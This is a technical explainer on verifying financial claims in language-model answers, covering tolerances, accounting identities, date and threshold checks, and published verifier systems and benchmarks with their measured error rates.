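The checker needs no tolerance for a total that the model added up from the printed figures, because adding the same figures should give the same result. It also needs none for counts or for bank records kept to the cent.

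### Supported, contradicted or undeterminable

A claim is supported if the cells give the stated amount within the tolerance, and contradicted if they give a different one. It is undeterminable if no cell matches what the claim describes, if several do (such as an original and a restated revenue figure), or if there is no agreed formula for the amount.

The meaning of a missing cell depends on the table. An income statement cannot settle a claim about the number of employees. The example bank record shows all the activity on the account, so a payment that is not in it did not happen, and the record contradicts a claim that it did.

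### The faulty summary, claim by claim

The summary of the six transactions contains three claims that a checker can test with amounts and counts alone.

| Claim | Rows | Result from the table | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| There were five cash deposits | D1, D2, D3, D4 | 4 | Contradicted |
| The deposits totalled $39,800 | D1, D2, D3, D4 | $38,900 | Contradicted |
| $38,500 was wired out | W1, W2 | $38,500 | Supported |

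The wrong total exceeds the right one by $900, which is divisible by 9. Swapping two neighbouring digits always produces such a difference. If the digits are a and b, the swap changes the number by 9 × (a − b) times a power of ten, which here is 9 × (9 − 8) × 100 = 900. Bookkeepers have long used this test, but it only hints at a swap, because about one difference in nine is divisible by 9 by chance.

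Another possible explanation is a fifth deposit of $900. Adding it to four deposits totalling $38,900 would give five deposits totalling $39,800, matching the summary. The model may have invented this deposit, or it may have received a longer table than the checker did. The checker should therefore confirm that both used the same rows before attributing the error to the model.

The $38,500 passes the check because the split separated the amount from its time condition, even though only W2 left within 24 hours of the last deposit. If the claim is instead "$38,500 was wired out within 24 hours of the last deposit", the code has to select the wires by time before adding them. The total is then $20,500, which contradicts the claim. Any condition that determines which rows to add should therefore stay with the amount.

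A reader can also check a bank account's totals together, because money in minus money out must equal the change in the balance. The table gives $38,900 − $38,500, an increase of $400, but the summary's totals imply an increase of $1,300. If the bank's export includes a running balance, comparing the totals with the change in that balance can reveal a wrong total or a missing row.

### Accounting identities

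Company accounts have more relationships of this kind. The SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), from the American securities regulator, explains the basic ones, and XBRL US's *Element Values Are Equal* (2015), a set of automatic checks for American filings, includes more detailed versions. The most useful are

- assets = liabilities + equity
- assets = current assets + non-current assets
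- gross profit = revenue − cost of sales
- operating profit = gross profit − operating expenses
- net profit = operating profit + interest income − interest expense − tax
- change in cash = cash flow from operations + from investing + from financing
- closing cash = opening cash + change in cash

XBRL US sets a tolerance of 2 for its identities. If this means two units of the last reported digit, it equals the limit derived above for a sum of three items, such as the three cash flows. For a sum of two items, the limit is 1.5 units. Rounded figures can only differ by a whole number of units, so rounding explains a difference of at most 1 unit, and a tolerance of 2 is slightly looser than necessary.

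#### When a line is missing

An accounting identity can fail even when every amount is correct. Suppose a company has assets of 1,000, liabilities of 600 and shareholders' equity of 350. The remaining 50 may be minority interest, the part of a subsidiary that belongs to outside shareholders. Some companies also have temporary equity, such as shares they may have to buy back. A check that leaves out these lines will report an error of 50. The three cash flows also do not add up to the change in cash if exchange rates changed the value of cash held in foreign currencies.

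The XBRL US check does not run if a required figure is missing, and it counts a missing optional figure as zero. Counting it as zero is reasonable for a complete filing, since a company without minority interest has no such line. It is riskier for a model's answer or a table extracted from a PDF, where the line may have been lost. The verdict should then be "undeterminable" until someone has checked the original.

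Companies also differ in which costs they include under each item. XBRL US's *Financial Statement Tables Calculation Check of Required Context* (2021) gives a sample error message for a company with revenue of $793,000, operating expenses of $89,995,000 and cost of revenue of $139,000. Subtracting both costs from revenue gives an operating loss of $89,341,000, but the company reported $89,202,000. The $139,000 difference equals the cost of revenue, probably because operating expenses already included it and the formula subtracted it twice.

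Apple's accounts follow the other convention. Its 2025 income statement, used as an example in *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), shows operating expenses of $62,151 million, which exclude the cost of goods sold. One fixed formula for operating profit would therefore give the wrong result for one of the two companies.

The size of a difference often suggests its cause. If it equals the amount on one line, the formula may have left out that line or counted it twice. If it equals twice the amount on a line, a sign is probably wrong. For example, Apple's operating income was $133,050 million and its income before tax was $132,729 million, so the $321 million difference must be an expense. If software drops the brackets around that figure when converting the table to text, adding it gives $133,371 million, which is too high by $642 million, or twice the expense.

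#### Errors that identities cannot catch

Every column of a balance sheet balances, so a model that copies the whole 2024 column and labels it 2025 will pass all the checks within that column. A model that changes every amount from millions to thousands will pass them too. Only binding each amount to the table can catch these errors.

XBRL International warned in March 2023 guidance that its calculation checks can raise false alarms when some facts are missing and can miss errors when the list of relationships is incomplete. The checks work only within a period, so comparing opening with closing cash needs separate code. That comparison is worth adding because it can catch a swapped year.

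### FinGround, claim-by-claim checking

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, April 2026) automates the whole procedure. The system retrieves relevant passages and tables and splits an answer into claims of six types. For a stated figure, it extracts the value, unit, period and company and looks for a matching cell. For a calculated figure, it chooses one of 47 formulas, takes the inputs from the table and recalculates the result, allowing a difference of up to 0.5%. A language model with 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate GPT-4o, labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The system then rewrites the claims that fail.

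Guo and colleagues tested a system for detecting hallucinated claims on 4,847 claims from answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old models. The system found 90.2% of the hallucinated claims, and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated. Calculated figures were wrong most often, in 28.4% of cases. Sorting the claims into six types instead of three raised the combined score for recall and precision from 87.1% to 91.4%. Using ten types brought no clear further gain.

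The full system reduced hallucinated claims much more than it increased correct answers. On FinQA, a set of questions about company reports, 18.6% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers were hallucinated, compared with 3.6% for the full system. Giving GPT-4o the same retrieved passages lowered its rate to 11.3%, so retrieval accounts for about half of the reduction. The share of correct answers rose only from 73.4% to 75.1%. On a stricter measure covering three sets of questions, the full system scored 71.2%, slightly below GPT-4o's 71.9%. An answer can contain only supported claims and still not answer the question, for example by giving operating profit when the user asked for net profit.

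Of the claims that the check labelled "supported", 94.7% were correct. This is the most useful result for someone deciding whether to rely on that label.

#### How a wrong amount gets past FinGround

Models do every step in FinGround except the recalculation. They split the answer into claims, recognise the type of each claim, find the evidence and choose the formula. The model that matches claims to evidence found 85.9% of the right pairs in a separate test. If it picks the wrong year's cell and the answer contains the same error, the two amounts agree and the check misses the error. The check can also miss a wrong formula, because the system looks for the formula that the claim implies.

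The 0.5% tolerance is another weakness. Apple's operating margin in 2025 was 133,050 ÷ 416,161, or 31.97%. A model that uses income before tax by mistake gets 31.89%, which the system would accept because the relative difference is 0.24%. A percentage tolerance also grows with the amount. For Apple's revenue of $416,161 million, 0.5% is about $2.1 billion, although the accounts are rounded to the nearest million.

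Guo and colleagues found that the system's recall fell to 71.4% when a wrong value was within 5% of the true one. Words such as "approximately" caused about half of the false alarms, and restated figures, where the documents contain both an old and a new value, caused 31%. In a four-week trial at a financial firm, analysts reported 27 errors that the system had missed, about 15 of which involved calculations. The system may have missed more, since analysts could report only the errors they noticed.

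### VeriFin, values from filings and a separate formula

VeriFin, from August 2026, is stricter about where values and formulas come from. A language model reads the question and the evidence and proposes the items, periods, units and formula needed to check the answer. VeriFin then looks up each item in the company's XBRL data, where every amount has an explicit unit and period. It uses the filed value even if the model extracted a different one. The formula must come from the question, the calculation relationships in the filing, a definition in its text, or a registry of 59 metrics that Hall and colleagues compiled. If VeriFin cannot find an item or an approved formula, it abstains.

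The last step uses Z3, a program that determines whether a set of equations and inequalities can all be true at once. Z3 receives the filed values, the formula and the condition that the answer differs from the calculated result by at most half a unit of the last reported digit. VeriFin accepts the answer if these can all be true and rejects it otherwise. For Apple's operating expenses, it would add 34,550 for research and 27,601 for selling and administration, and accept 62,151. Ordinary code would give the same result for a sum like this, but Z3 can also identify the conditions that conflict.

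Half a unit is the right tolerance for an answer calculated from the printed figures. It is too strict when the answer is the company's own total, which can differ from the sum of two printed items by a whole unit.

#### What "zero false accepts" means

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on three sets of questions. They built the largest, XBRLFiling, from the calculation relationships in the annual reports of 28 American companies. It has 600 questions on 15 metrics, with the requested total hidden. The other two sets are 67 questions from FinanceBench and 403 from TAT-DQA, both existing tests on financial documents. Six models answered the questions, and VeriFin accepted no answer that was known to be wrong. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six. The numbers of wrong answers rejected are calculated from the published accuracy scores.

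| Test | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | 560 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| FinanceBench | 34 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| TAT-DQA | 282 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 80 |

The table leaves out three answers whose correctness nobody could determine. In it, VeriFin gave verdicts on only 20 wrong answers from GPT-5.5. It rejected all 20, but the share of such errors it would accept could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The evidence is much stronger for Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model. VeriFin rejected all 460 of its wrong answers on XBRLFiling that received a verdict, which lowers the limit to about 0.7%. But a weak model's errors are probably easier to catch.

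VeriFin also fails to accept many correct answers. On FinanceBench, it accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's answers, although it rejected just five for good reason. It did much better on XBRLFiling, but those questions come from the same calculation relationships that VeriFin uses as a source of formulas. The FinanceBench result is therefore a better guide to how it would perform on questions that analysts write themselves, although the registry favoured VeriFin there too, since 19 of its 59 metrics were written for FinanceBench.

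#### How a wrong amount could get past VeriFin

Hall and colleagues found that the language model that plans the check sometimes misinterprets the question. VeriFin rejected one correct answer about the 2025 financial year because the model checked it against figures for 2026. It rejected another because the model mistook the net value of a company's property and equipment for the gross value and subtracted depreciation again.

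The same mistake would cause a false accept if the answering model also made it. In the earlier example, a company had revenue of 540 in the first half of the year and 290 in the second quarter. If a user asks for second-quarter revenue and both models choose the six-month period, the answer and the filed value are both 540, so VeriFin accepts the answer. Shared misreadings are plausible because the two models work from the same retrieved passages, although none appeared among the answers with known correctness. A wrong entry in the registry would be worse, because it would affect every question about that metric.

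### VeNRA, a ledger of facts

VeNRA, published in March 2026, is designed to keep wrong amounts out of answers. Before anyone asks a question, it turns documents into a ledger in which each row has a company, an item, a value, a unit, a scale, a period and a supporting quotation. Ordinary code reads the tables, and a language model extracts facts from the prose. For each question, another model writes a Python program that calculates the answer from ledger rows.

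Each fact from the prose has to pass two tests, which Agand calls a double lock. The software must find the quotation, or at least the number in it, in the source passage, and at least 30% of the significant words in the item's name must also appear there. The double lock rejected 754 of the 2,541 proposed facts.

These tests catch invented numbers and invented items, but they can miss a wrong pairing of the two. Suppose a passage says that revenue was $120 million in 2024 and $150 million in 2025. If the model records revenue for 2025 as 120, the fact passes because the passage contains both the number and the word "revenue". Elsewhere in the paper, Agand describes the second test as a rereading that also confirms the company and the period. That would catch the error, but it would again depend on a model reading the passage correctly.

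#### The 1.2% hallucination rate

Agand tested VeNRA on questions from TAT-QA, FinQA and FinanceBench, and compared it with a Gemini model that reasoned in text from retrieved passages. (The paper gives the Gemini version as 1.5 Pro in one place and 3 Flash in others.) The reported hallucination rate was 1.2% for VeNRA and 4.1% for Gemini, and the share of exactly correct answers was 49.1% for VeNRA and 39.2% for Gemini.

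The system thus had a 1.2% hallucination rate but failed to give the right answer about half the time. Both figures are possible because Agand counts a hallucination only if an incorrect answer contains a number with no basis in the source. A real number from the wrong row or year does not count, although it is a hallucination in the sense used here. The published percentages fit a test of 171 questions, which would mean 84 correct answers, 87 incorrect ones and two counted hallucinations. The baseline had seven. A difference of five cases could easily be due to chance, so the test does not establish that VeNRA reduces even this narrow kind of hallucination.

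Some of the 87 failures were not wrong amounts. Only 68.8% of the programs ran on the first attempt, and in 40 cases the system did not retrieve the right evidence. In another 13 cases it confused similar items, such as two measures of operating income. The baseline did so in 10 cases, so the ledger evidently did not solve the problem of choosing the right row.

Like any model that writes code, this one still chooses the inputs and the formula. Agand's instructions allow it to take a value directly from the text if the ledger row looks faulty. This helps when the ledger is wrong, but it also lets unchecked values into the calculation.

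Agand therefore adds a small model to audit the finished answers. The model wrongly flagged 18.5% of the correct answers in one test. To train it, Agand took correct answers and either replaced an amount with the one in the neighbouring cell, or replaced an input to a calculation and reran the code. The same method can test any amount checker. If the checker still accepts a revenue figure after it has been swapped with last year's, it is checking only that the number appears somewhere in the table, not that it matches the right cell.

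## Checking dates, order, periods and thresholds

The check on amounts found two of the five errors in the bank summary. The other three concern the order of two payments, a 24-hour window and the reporting limit. Code can test each of these claims as an inequality between values from the table. Preparing the values takes more care than comparing them, because dates and period labels can be ambiguous.

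### One format for dates, two dates for each period

The checker should convert every date to one format, such as 2026-03-05, and attach a time zone to every time. If an export contains an ambiguous date such as 5/4/2026, other rows may show which number is the day, since a number above 12 cannot be a month. If no row does, someone has to ask the bank.

Suppose the example bank is in New York. Its wire system records local time, but its branch system exports times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is five hours ahead of New York in early March. The third deposit, made at 11:02, then appears as 16:02, while the first wire stays at 15:30. A program that ignores the time zones will place the wire 32 minutes before the deposit and confirm the summary's error. Converting all times to UTC avoids this and also gives the right elapsed time across the clock change on 8 March.

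The checker also has to choose the right date. A bank may record both when a customer made a payment and when the bank posted it, and a company's annual report has a year-end date and a later filing date. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) studied a similar choice in legal documents, using a language model to read the text and ordinary code to calculate the deadlines. They audited ten date calculations that a model had extracted from contracts, and only three were sound. The lengths of the periods were nearly always consistent, but the model often attached them to the wrong event or party. In one case, it counted 21 days from the date of a letter instead of from the agreement's entry into force.

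A period label needs a start date and an end date. For a company whose year starts on 1 January, the second quarter of 2026 runs from 1 April to 30 June 2026. If the 2026 financial year started on 1 July 2025, the second quarter runs from 1 October to 31 December 2025. Some companies call a year that ends on 31 January 2026 their 2025 year, and others call it 2026. Where XBRL data is available, its dates show which period the label refers to.

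In code, it helps to store the end of a period as the first moment after it, so that the second quarter runs from 1 April up to, but not including, 1 July. A payment at exactly midnight then belongs to only one period. Months should not be converted to a fixed number of days, because three months from 1 February 2026 is 89 days and three months from 1 April is 91.

### The faulty summary as inequalities

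The test for "A happened before B" is t(A) < t(B), where t(A) and t(B) are the recorded times of A and B. For "A happened within 24 hours after B", the test is 0 ≤ t(A) − t(B) ≤ 24 hours. For "A happened during the period", it is start ≤ t(A) < end. The next table applies these tests to the summary.

| Claim | Test | Values in the records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activity took place between 2 and 9 March | 2 March, 00:00 ≤ every time < 10 March, 00:00 | 2 March, 09:14 to 9 March, 10:50 | Supported |
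| The first wire left before the third deposit | t(W1) < t(D3) | W1 left 4 hours 28 minutes after D3 | Contradicted |
| $38,500 was wired out within 24 hours of the last deposit | Sum of wires no more than 24 hours from D4 = $38,500 | Only W2 qualifies, for $20,500 | Contradicted |
| Each deposit was above $10,000 | Smallest deposit > $10,000 | $9,500 | Contradicted |

The last test shows only that at least one deposit was not above the limit. To show that all four were below it, the code has to test the largest deposit, $9,900.

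"Within 24 hours of the last deposit" does not specify whether the wires left before or after it. The code can check both readings and refer the question to a person only if the verdicts differ. Here the verdicts agree, because W2 left 45 minutes after the deposit and W1 left more than three days before it.

#### If the records have no clock times

Many exports give dates but no times. D3 and W1 both happened on 5 March, so the claim that the wire left first cannot be proved or disproved from such an export. The order of the rows does not help unless the bank confirms that the export lists payments in the order they happened.

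The 24-hour claim can still be tested. Even if W1 left just before midnight on 5 March and D4 arrived just after midnight on 9 March, they were about 71 hours apart. W1 therefore falls outside the window, and the $38,500 must be wrong. Treating each date as a range of possible times, just as the amount check treats each rounded figure as a range of possible amounts, shows which claims can be checked from the dates alone.

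### Which threshold, over what window

A reporting threshold depends on when and where a payment took place, and on the type of institution. For example, FinCEN's order for money services businesses near the south-western border raised the threshold from $200 to $1,000 in September 2025, according to the news report *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*. From 7 March to 2 September 2026, the order covered parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas, according to the legal blog post *FinCEN Issues Expanded Southwest Border Geographic Targeting Order* (2026). The order that took effect on 3 September lists areas only in Texas and New Mexico, so a covered business in California had to report a $1,500 cash transaction made on 2 September but not one made on 3 September.

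The current order also describes a threshold check with the wrong limit. It tells businesses to ignore any message from the filing system that a transaction is below $10,000.

A checker needs a list of limits with the dates, places and institutions to which each applies. The list should exclude proposed limits. In November 2026, for example, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to lower a record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers to $250, so the existing $3,000 threshold still applies (EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*). A model trained on text about the plan could easily give the lower figure.

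The checker must also add up payments over the right period, which is one business day for a bank's cash reports. BankersOnline's *Bank Secrecy Basics, Part 6 Multiple Transactions* defines a business day as one on which the bank routinely posts transactions to accounts. Casinos use a "gaming day" instead, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313*. Any two of the four example deposits total at least $19,200, so they would require a report if they fell on the same business day.

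The wording of a limit determines whether the exact amount is included. The general rule in eCFR covers totals of "more than $10,000", so the test is total > 10,000. The border order covers "$1,000 or more, but not more than $10,000", which means 1,000 ≤ amount ≤ 10,000. For suspicious transactions at mutual funds, *31 CFR 1024.320 Reports by mutual funds of suspicious transactions* uses "at least $5,000", or amount ≥ 5,000. Code that confuses > with ≥ fails only when the amount equals the limit. Customers often pay in round sums, so programmers should test the code with exactly $10,000.

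### Checking claims against each other

A checker without the records can still test whether a summary's claims about time could all be true together. It can use a method that *Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991) describes for what are now called simple temporal networks.

Each event is a point in the network, and each claim limits the time between two events. If B happened between a and b hours after A, then

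a ≤ t(B) − t(A) ≤ b

This is the same as two upper limits, t(B) − t(A) ≤ b and t(A) − t(B) ≤ −a. In the network, the first is an arrow from A to B with weight b, and the second is an arrow from B to A with weight −a.

Suppose a summary makes three claims about a deposit (D), a wire (W) and the closing of the account (C), with times in hours.

| Claim | Inequality | Arrow | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
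| The wire left at most 2 hours after the deposit | t(W) − t(D) ≤ 2 | D to W | 2 |
| The customer closed the account at most 3 hours after the wire | t(C) − t(W) ≤ 3 | W to C | 3 |
| The customer closed the account at least 6 hours after the deposit | t(D) − t(C) ≤ −6 | C to D | −6 |

Any two of these claims could be true together, so comparing them in pairs finds no contradiction. The three arrows form a cycle from D through W and C back to D, and their weights add up to 2 + 3 − 6 = −1. Adding the left sides of the inequalities gives 0, because each of the three times appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Together the claims imply 0 ≤ −1, so they cannot all be true.

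A cycle with a negative total always means a contradiction. If there is no such cycle, some set of times satisfies all the claims, by a theorem that Dechter and colleagues credit to earlier authors. Standard shortest-path algorithms can quickly find either such times or a negative cycle, even in large networks.

If the last claim said "at least 4 hours", the cycle would total +1 and the claims would be compatible. The network would also narrow down when the wire left. The customer closed the account at least 4 hours after the deposit and at most 3 hours after the wire, so the wire must have left at least 1 hour after the deposit. A claim that it left 20 minutes after the deposit would contradict this.

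The checker can also put recorded times into the same network. It adds a fixed starting point, such as midnight at the start of 5 March, and measures each time from it in minutes. D3 is then at 662 and W1 at 930. The claim that W1 came at least a minute before D3 adds an arrow from D3 to W1 with the weight −1. The cycle from midnight to D3, to W1 and back to midnight totals 662 − 1 − 930 = −269. Because this total is negative, the claim contradicts the records.

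A negative cycle shows that at least one of its claims is wrong, but not which one. The method also becomes much slower when claims contain alternatives, such as "within an hour or after a week". The checker may have to try every combination, so ten claims with two alternatives each can require checking 1,024 networks.

#### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Claims can agree with each other and all be false. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) measured this in October 2026 with 360 English narratives in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Five models chose one of 13 time relations, such as "before", "overlaps" and "during", for every pair of events. The models stated each relation in both directions, so the two answers could conflict.

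DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the most consistent model, contradicted itself in only 0.3% of pairs but was wrong on 24.7% of the relations it answered. When a program replaced the answers for each narrative with the closest consistent set of relations, accuracy on the relations the four main models had answered changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. Depending on the model, 22% to 55% of the changed answers went from wrong to right. The researchers' labels were inconsistent for 32 narratives, so some of the "wrong" answers may be right. Still, the result is a good reason to check the records before letting software resolve a contradiction.

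Zhyrko and colleagues found the same problem with dates. In August 2026, they asked GPT-5.4 six related questions about each of seven employment cases, including the deadline, the date of the claim and the number of days it was late. The model contradicted itself in four cases when they asked the questions separately, and in none when they asked them together. However, it judged five cases correctly when asked separately and four when asked together. Seven cases are too few to show that consistency made the model less accurate, but it still misjudged three cases when its answers were consistent.

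A more useful check compares a model's conclusion with its own working. In another test on these cases, GPT-5.4's verdict contradicted its calculation in two of seven answers. Across GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions, this happened in six of 21 answers, and in all six the model called a late claim timely. The required format put the verdict before the calculation, which may have caused the contradictions. Asking for the calculation first might help, but the study did not test this.

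### Periods in company accounts

In company accounts, flows such as revenue must add up over time, so the four quarters must sum to the year. The company in the earlier example had revenue of 1,000 in 2025, including 230 in the first quarter and 250 in the second. Suppose it had 255 in the third and 265 in the fourth. If a model gives the half-year figure of 480 as second-quarter revenue, its quarters add up to 1,230 instead of 1,000. The excess of 230 equals first-quarter revenue, which suggests that the model used a year-to-date figure.

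Under the formula for rounded sums, the sum of four quarters can differ from the annual total by up to 2.5 units of the last digit, which in practice means 2 because the difference is a whole number of units. Passing this check is not evidence that the figures are right if someone calculated the fourth quarter by subtracting the nine-month total from the annual total, because the quarters then have to add up. The check also does not apply to amounts measured at a single date, or to earnings per share, since the number of shares can change during the year.

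The opening balance of one period must equal the closing balance of the period before. If a company held cash of 80 on 31 December 2025, it must have started 2026 with 80. An answer that gives the balance from the end of 2024 as the opening balance for 2026 fails this test, even if every figure in it comes from a real balance sheet. Before comparing balances, the checker should confirm that the later period starts where the earlier one ends, because a missing quarter would also cause a difference.

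Both rules can fail when a company restates its accounts, for example to correct an error or apply a new accounting policy. The 2026 report may then give revenue for 2025 as 980, while the four original quarters still add up to 1,000. The checker should record which filing each figure comes from and apply the rules to figures on the same basis. It should accept a restatement as the explanation only if a later filing contains the revised figure, because otherwise almost any wrong opening balance could pass the check.

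### Altering the input

The checks so far test one answer. Testers can also change the table in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, ask the same question again and compare the model's answers. They do not need an answer key, but they should first repeat the original question several times, because a model's answers can vary even when the table stays the same.

| Change to the table | What must stay the same | What may or must change |
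|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the rows | Every amount, order, duration and threshold verdict, if all rows have clock times | References to row positions |
| Move all dates by the same number of whole weeks | Amounts, counts and order | Dates in the answer, which must move equally |
| Replace all events after a cut-off | Every answer about the position at the cut-off | Answers about the whole period |
| Exchange the times of D3 and W1 | Totals for the whole period | The order of the two, which must reverse |

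The last change matters because a model that ignores the table would pass the other tests by always giving the same answer.

Shuffling is worthwhile because some models seem to rely on the order of a list. In tests by Sakhawat and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered only 37.5% or 23.2% of before-and-after questions correctly when the list gave the later event first, depending on whether the story told the events in chronological order. DeepSeek scored between 91% and 92% when only the list or only the story reversed the order, and 73.9% when both did. The texts were stories, so the rates for bank records could be quite different.

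Dates should move by whole weeks so that no payment moves onto or off a weekend. If all the example dates moved one day earlier, D1 would fall on Sunday 1 March and D2 on Monday 2 March. The bank would have to count both towards Monday, for a total of $19,300, and file a report that the original dates do not require. Even a shift of whole weeks can move a payment onto a holiday, into another quarter or past the date on which a limit changed. It can also change a duration. If the example moved one week later, every payment would fall after the clock change, and the time between W1 and D4 would be an hour longer.

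Testers can also move one value across a limit in small steps. Zhyrko and colleagues did this with the date of dismissal in their seven cases, making 61 versions of each. The verdict should change between timely and late only once per case, for a total of seven changes. Gemma 4 E4B changed its verdict 68 times and Llama 3.1 8B 117 times. When these small models only extracted the facts and code calculated the deadline, the counts fell to 24 and 18, respectively.

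Gemma's accuracy was 90.2% with code and 61.2% without, counting only the versions it answered in both conditions. However, the system with code declined to answer a third of the versions. If these count as errors, its accuracy was 60.4%, slightly below Gemma's 64.6% without code. The same code calculated the answer key, so the test could not detect a mistake in the legal rule.

In the bank example, testers could raise D4 from $9,900 to $10,100 in steps of $50. The model should classify the deposit as requiring a report at every step from $10,050 upwards and at no step below that.

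#### KONTOGRAPH's test of later events

In August 2026, Abolfadl (2026), in *KONTOGRAPH*, used altered events to test software that screens instant euro payments for money laundering. The software calculates 29 features for each payment, such as how much an account has recently sent. Each feature may use only earlier events, or the system will look better in tests than it could in practice. In *KONTOGRAPH*, the permitted window for a payment at time t is

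t − W ≤ time of event < t

where W is the length of the window. The test generates random streams of events, calculates the features, replaces every event at or after t with a different one, and calculates them again. Nothing calculated for a time before t may change. Another test checks that two versions of the software, one for historical data and one for live payments, give identical values.

Together, the tests found three defects that had passed a review of the code:

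- For an account's first payment, a database query counted one earlier payment instead of none.
- The live version confused an account's roles as payer and payee, so a request for its outgoing payments could return its incoming ones.
- The live version could not exclude other events in the same millisecond as the payment.

Abolfadl says all three violated the time rule and would have inflated the system's results, but gives no figures for how much. Only the last involves an event that the window should exclude. The other two create a false history for an account without using later events, so comparing the two versions is more likely to have revealed them.

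*KONTOGRAPH* tests a data pipeline on simulated payments, but its method can easily be applied to language models. A tester could ask a model how much cash the example customer had deposited by the end of 5 March, then replace D4 and W2 with other payments and ask again. The answer should be $29,000 both times. The test is also useful for the checker's own code, which can contain any of the three mistakes above where it counts or selects payments.

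### Few measured systems

Several systems check times, but few publications measure how well these checks work on a model's answers. In *NeSTR* (2025), the language model judges whether its own conclusions fit the dates, so it may repeat a misreading. *TCAR-Gen* (2026) lowers the score of a chain of evidence for each contradiction in timestamps or event order. *ChronoSynth* (2026) queries the underlying data, as a strict check should, but uses the result to correct model-written questions rather than answers.

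The closest financial example is a system by Torres and colleagues for money-laundering alerts. Its verifier compares amounts, dates, order and thresholds with the evidence and returns failed drafts to the model for repair. The published error rate combines wrong order with wrong amounts. According to the description of the experiment, the verifier ran on every language-model version of the system, so no comparison isolates its effect. The researchers also describe a test that reorders equivalent transactions, but report no result for it. The number of order and timing errors that such a verifier catches in financial answers is therefore still unknown.

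## Using a language model to find errors

Code can test a claim only after someone has matched it to the right cells and chosen a formula. It is quicker to give a language model the document and ask whether anything is wrong. Recall is the share of real errors that such a checker flags, and the false positive rate is the share of correct items that it flags. Judging a checker requires both, because one that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

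### FinVerBench, a test on company accounts

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether fixed rules and language models can tell consistent accounts from inconsistent ones. The consistent accounts are the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 large American companies, rebuilt from their XBRL data. A program made 1,942 inconsistent sets by raising or lowering one figure in each by 0.5% to 20%. The changes affect sums within a statement, links between statements, such as the closing cash that appears in both the cash flow statement and the balance sheet, or links between one year and the next.

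#### Fixed rules

Panda first ran a program with 15 rules, most of them accounting identities like those described earlier. The program flagged none of the clean sets but caught only 52.8% of the errors. It found every error in a link between statements, 31% of the errors in sums and 14% of the errors between years. With almost no tolerance, small errors were as easy to catch as large ones, because detection depended only on whether a rule covered the figure. With a tolerance of 1%, the share of errors caught fell to 38.6%.

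The lack of false alarms is weak evidence of how the program would do on other accounts, because Panda chose rules that hold exactly in the clean data and, where a company reported no total for its liabilities, calculated one that made the balance sheet balance.

Doubling the number of rules to 30 raised recall to 100%, but the program flagged every set, including all 43 clean ones, so this recall doesn't show that it can tell faulty sets from clean ones. Some of the added rules compare a total with only some of its components. For example, one rule requires spending on buildings and equipment to equal all the cash used for investing, which also includes acquisitions.

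#### Fourteen runs with language models

Panda compared language models on the 43 clean sets and 62 faulty ones. Each model received the accounts as text with a checklist of relationships to work through, and had to state whether there was an error. Panda ran the three GPT-5 models in May 2026 and the others in March.

| Checker | Faulty sets flagged | Clean sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
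| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| The 15 fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% |

Nine of the fourteen models flagged at least 95% of the clean sets. Seven of them gave the same verdict every time, so their verdicts were uninformative. Llama 4 Scout was hardly better, because it flagged clean sets almost as often as faulty ones.

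Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged everything. Because a newer model can do worse than its predecessor, anyone who uses a model as a checker should repeat the test whenever the version changes.

#### Cisco's missing current assets

The models that reported errors in error-free accounts mostly did the arithmetic correctly. For example, GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory and got $18.2 billion. The accounts gave total current assets of $35.0 billion, and the model reported the gap as an error because it treated the items shown as a complete list. The remaining $16.8 billion was in other current assets, which the simplified statement left out.

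Panda read all 41 of GPT-4.1's false alarms and found that in 39 of them the figures did differ, but for a harmless reason. The most common type, with 11 cases, was a mismatch in the operating income formula. A calculator would not have helped, because it would have confirmed the difference. The model needed to allow for the list being incomplete.

GPT-4.1 accepted only two clean sets, those of UPS and Berkshire Hathaway. The visible items in both happened to add up to nearly the printed totals, so these verdicts are no evidence that the model could allow for missing lines.

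#### A checklist that invites false alarms

The prompt probably caused many of the false alarms. Its checklist included questions about whether cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets, and whether current assets plus property and equipment add up to total assets. The second sum is wrong for any company with goodwill or long-term investments. A model that followed the checklist literally had to report an error in most clean sets.

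Panda acknowledges this problem and has published a second prompt, which tells the model that a list may leave out items, but the paper gives no results for that prompt. MiniMax M2.5 also flagged everything when given a plain instruction without the checklist, so the checklist cannot fully explain that model's result. Nobody has run the same comparison for the other eight models.

The answer format was another difficulty, because models could only reply that there was an error or that there was none. In Amazon's clean accounts, income before tax less tax came to $60.9 billion, but net income was $77.7 billion. Panda attributes the difference to income from part-owned companies and other items that the statement did not show. A careful accountant with only those figures would want to see the missing lines before judging, but the format did not allow for that. In-house tests should offer a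 third answer, such as "cannot tell".

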